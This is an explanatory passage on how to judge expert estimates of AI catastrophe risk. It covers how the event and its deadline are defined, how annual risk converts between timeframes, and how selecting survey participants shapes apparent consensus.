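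The definition of the event matters as much as the number. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" can mean extinction, a permanent loss of human power or the collapse of civilisation. The deadline can also change when others repeat an estimate. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", but The Irish Times reported a chance of more than 10% by 2030. If the annual risk is constant, 10% over ten years is only about 4% by 2030. A good definition also states what people will do about the risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about harm over five years under two scenarios, including one in which governments and organisations make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

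Finally, the value of agreement as evidence depends on how the participants were selected. To join that survey, people needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They also identified their own areas of expertise, and 79% completed all three rounds. Requirements like these exclude people who know little about the subject, but also many who looked at it briefly and decided that the risk wasn't worth working on. Selection also affects public statements, though less visibly. A researcher at an AI company who thinks the risk is 0.1% has little reason to say so publicly, and newspapers have little reason to report it if she does.
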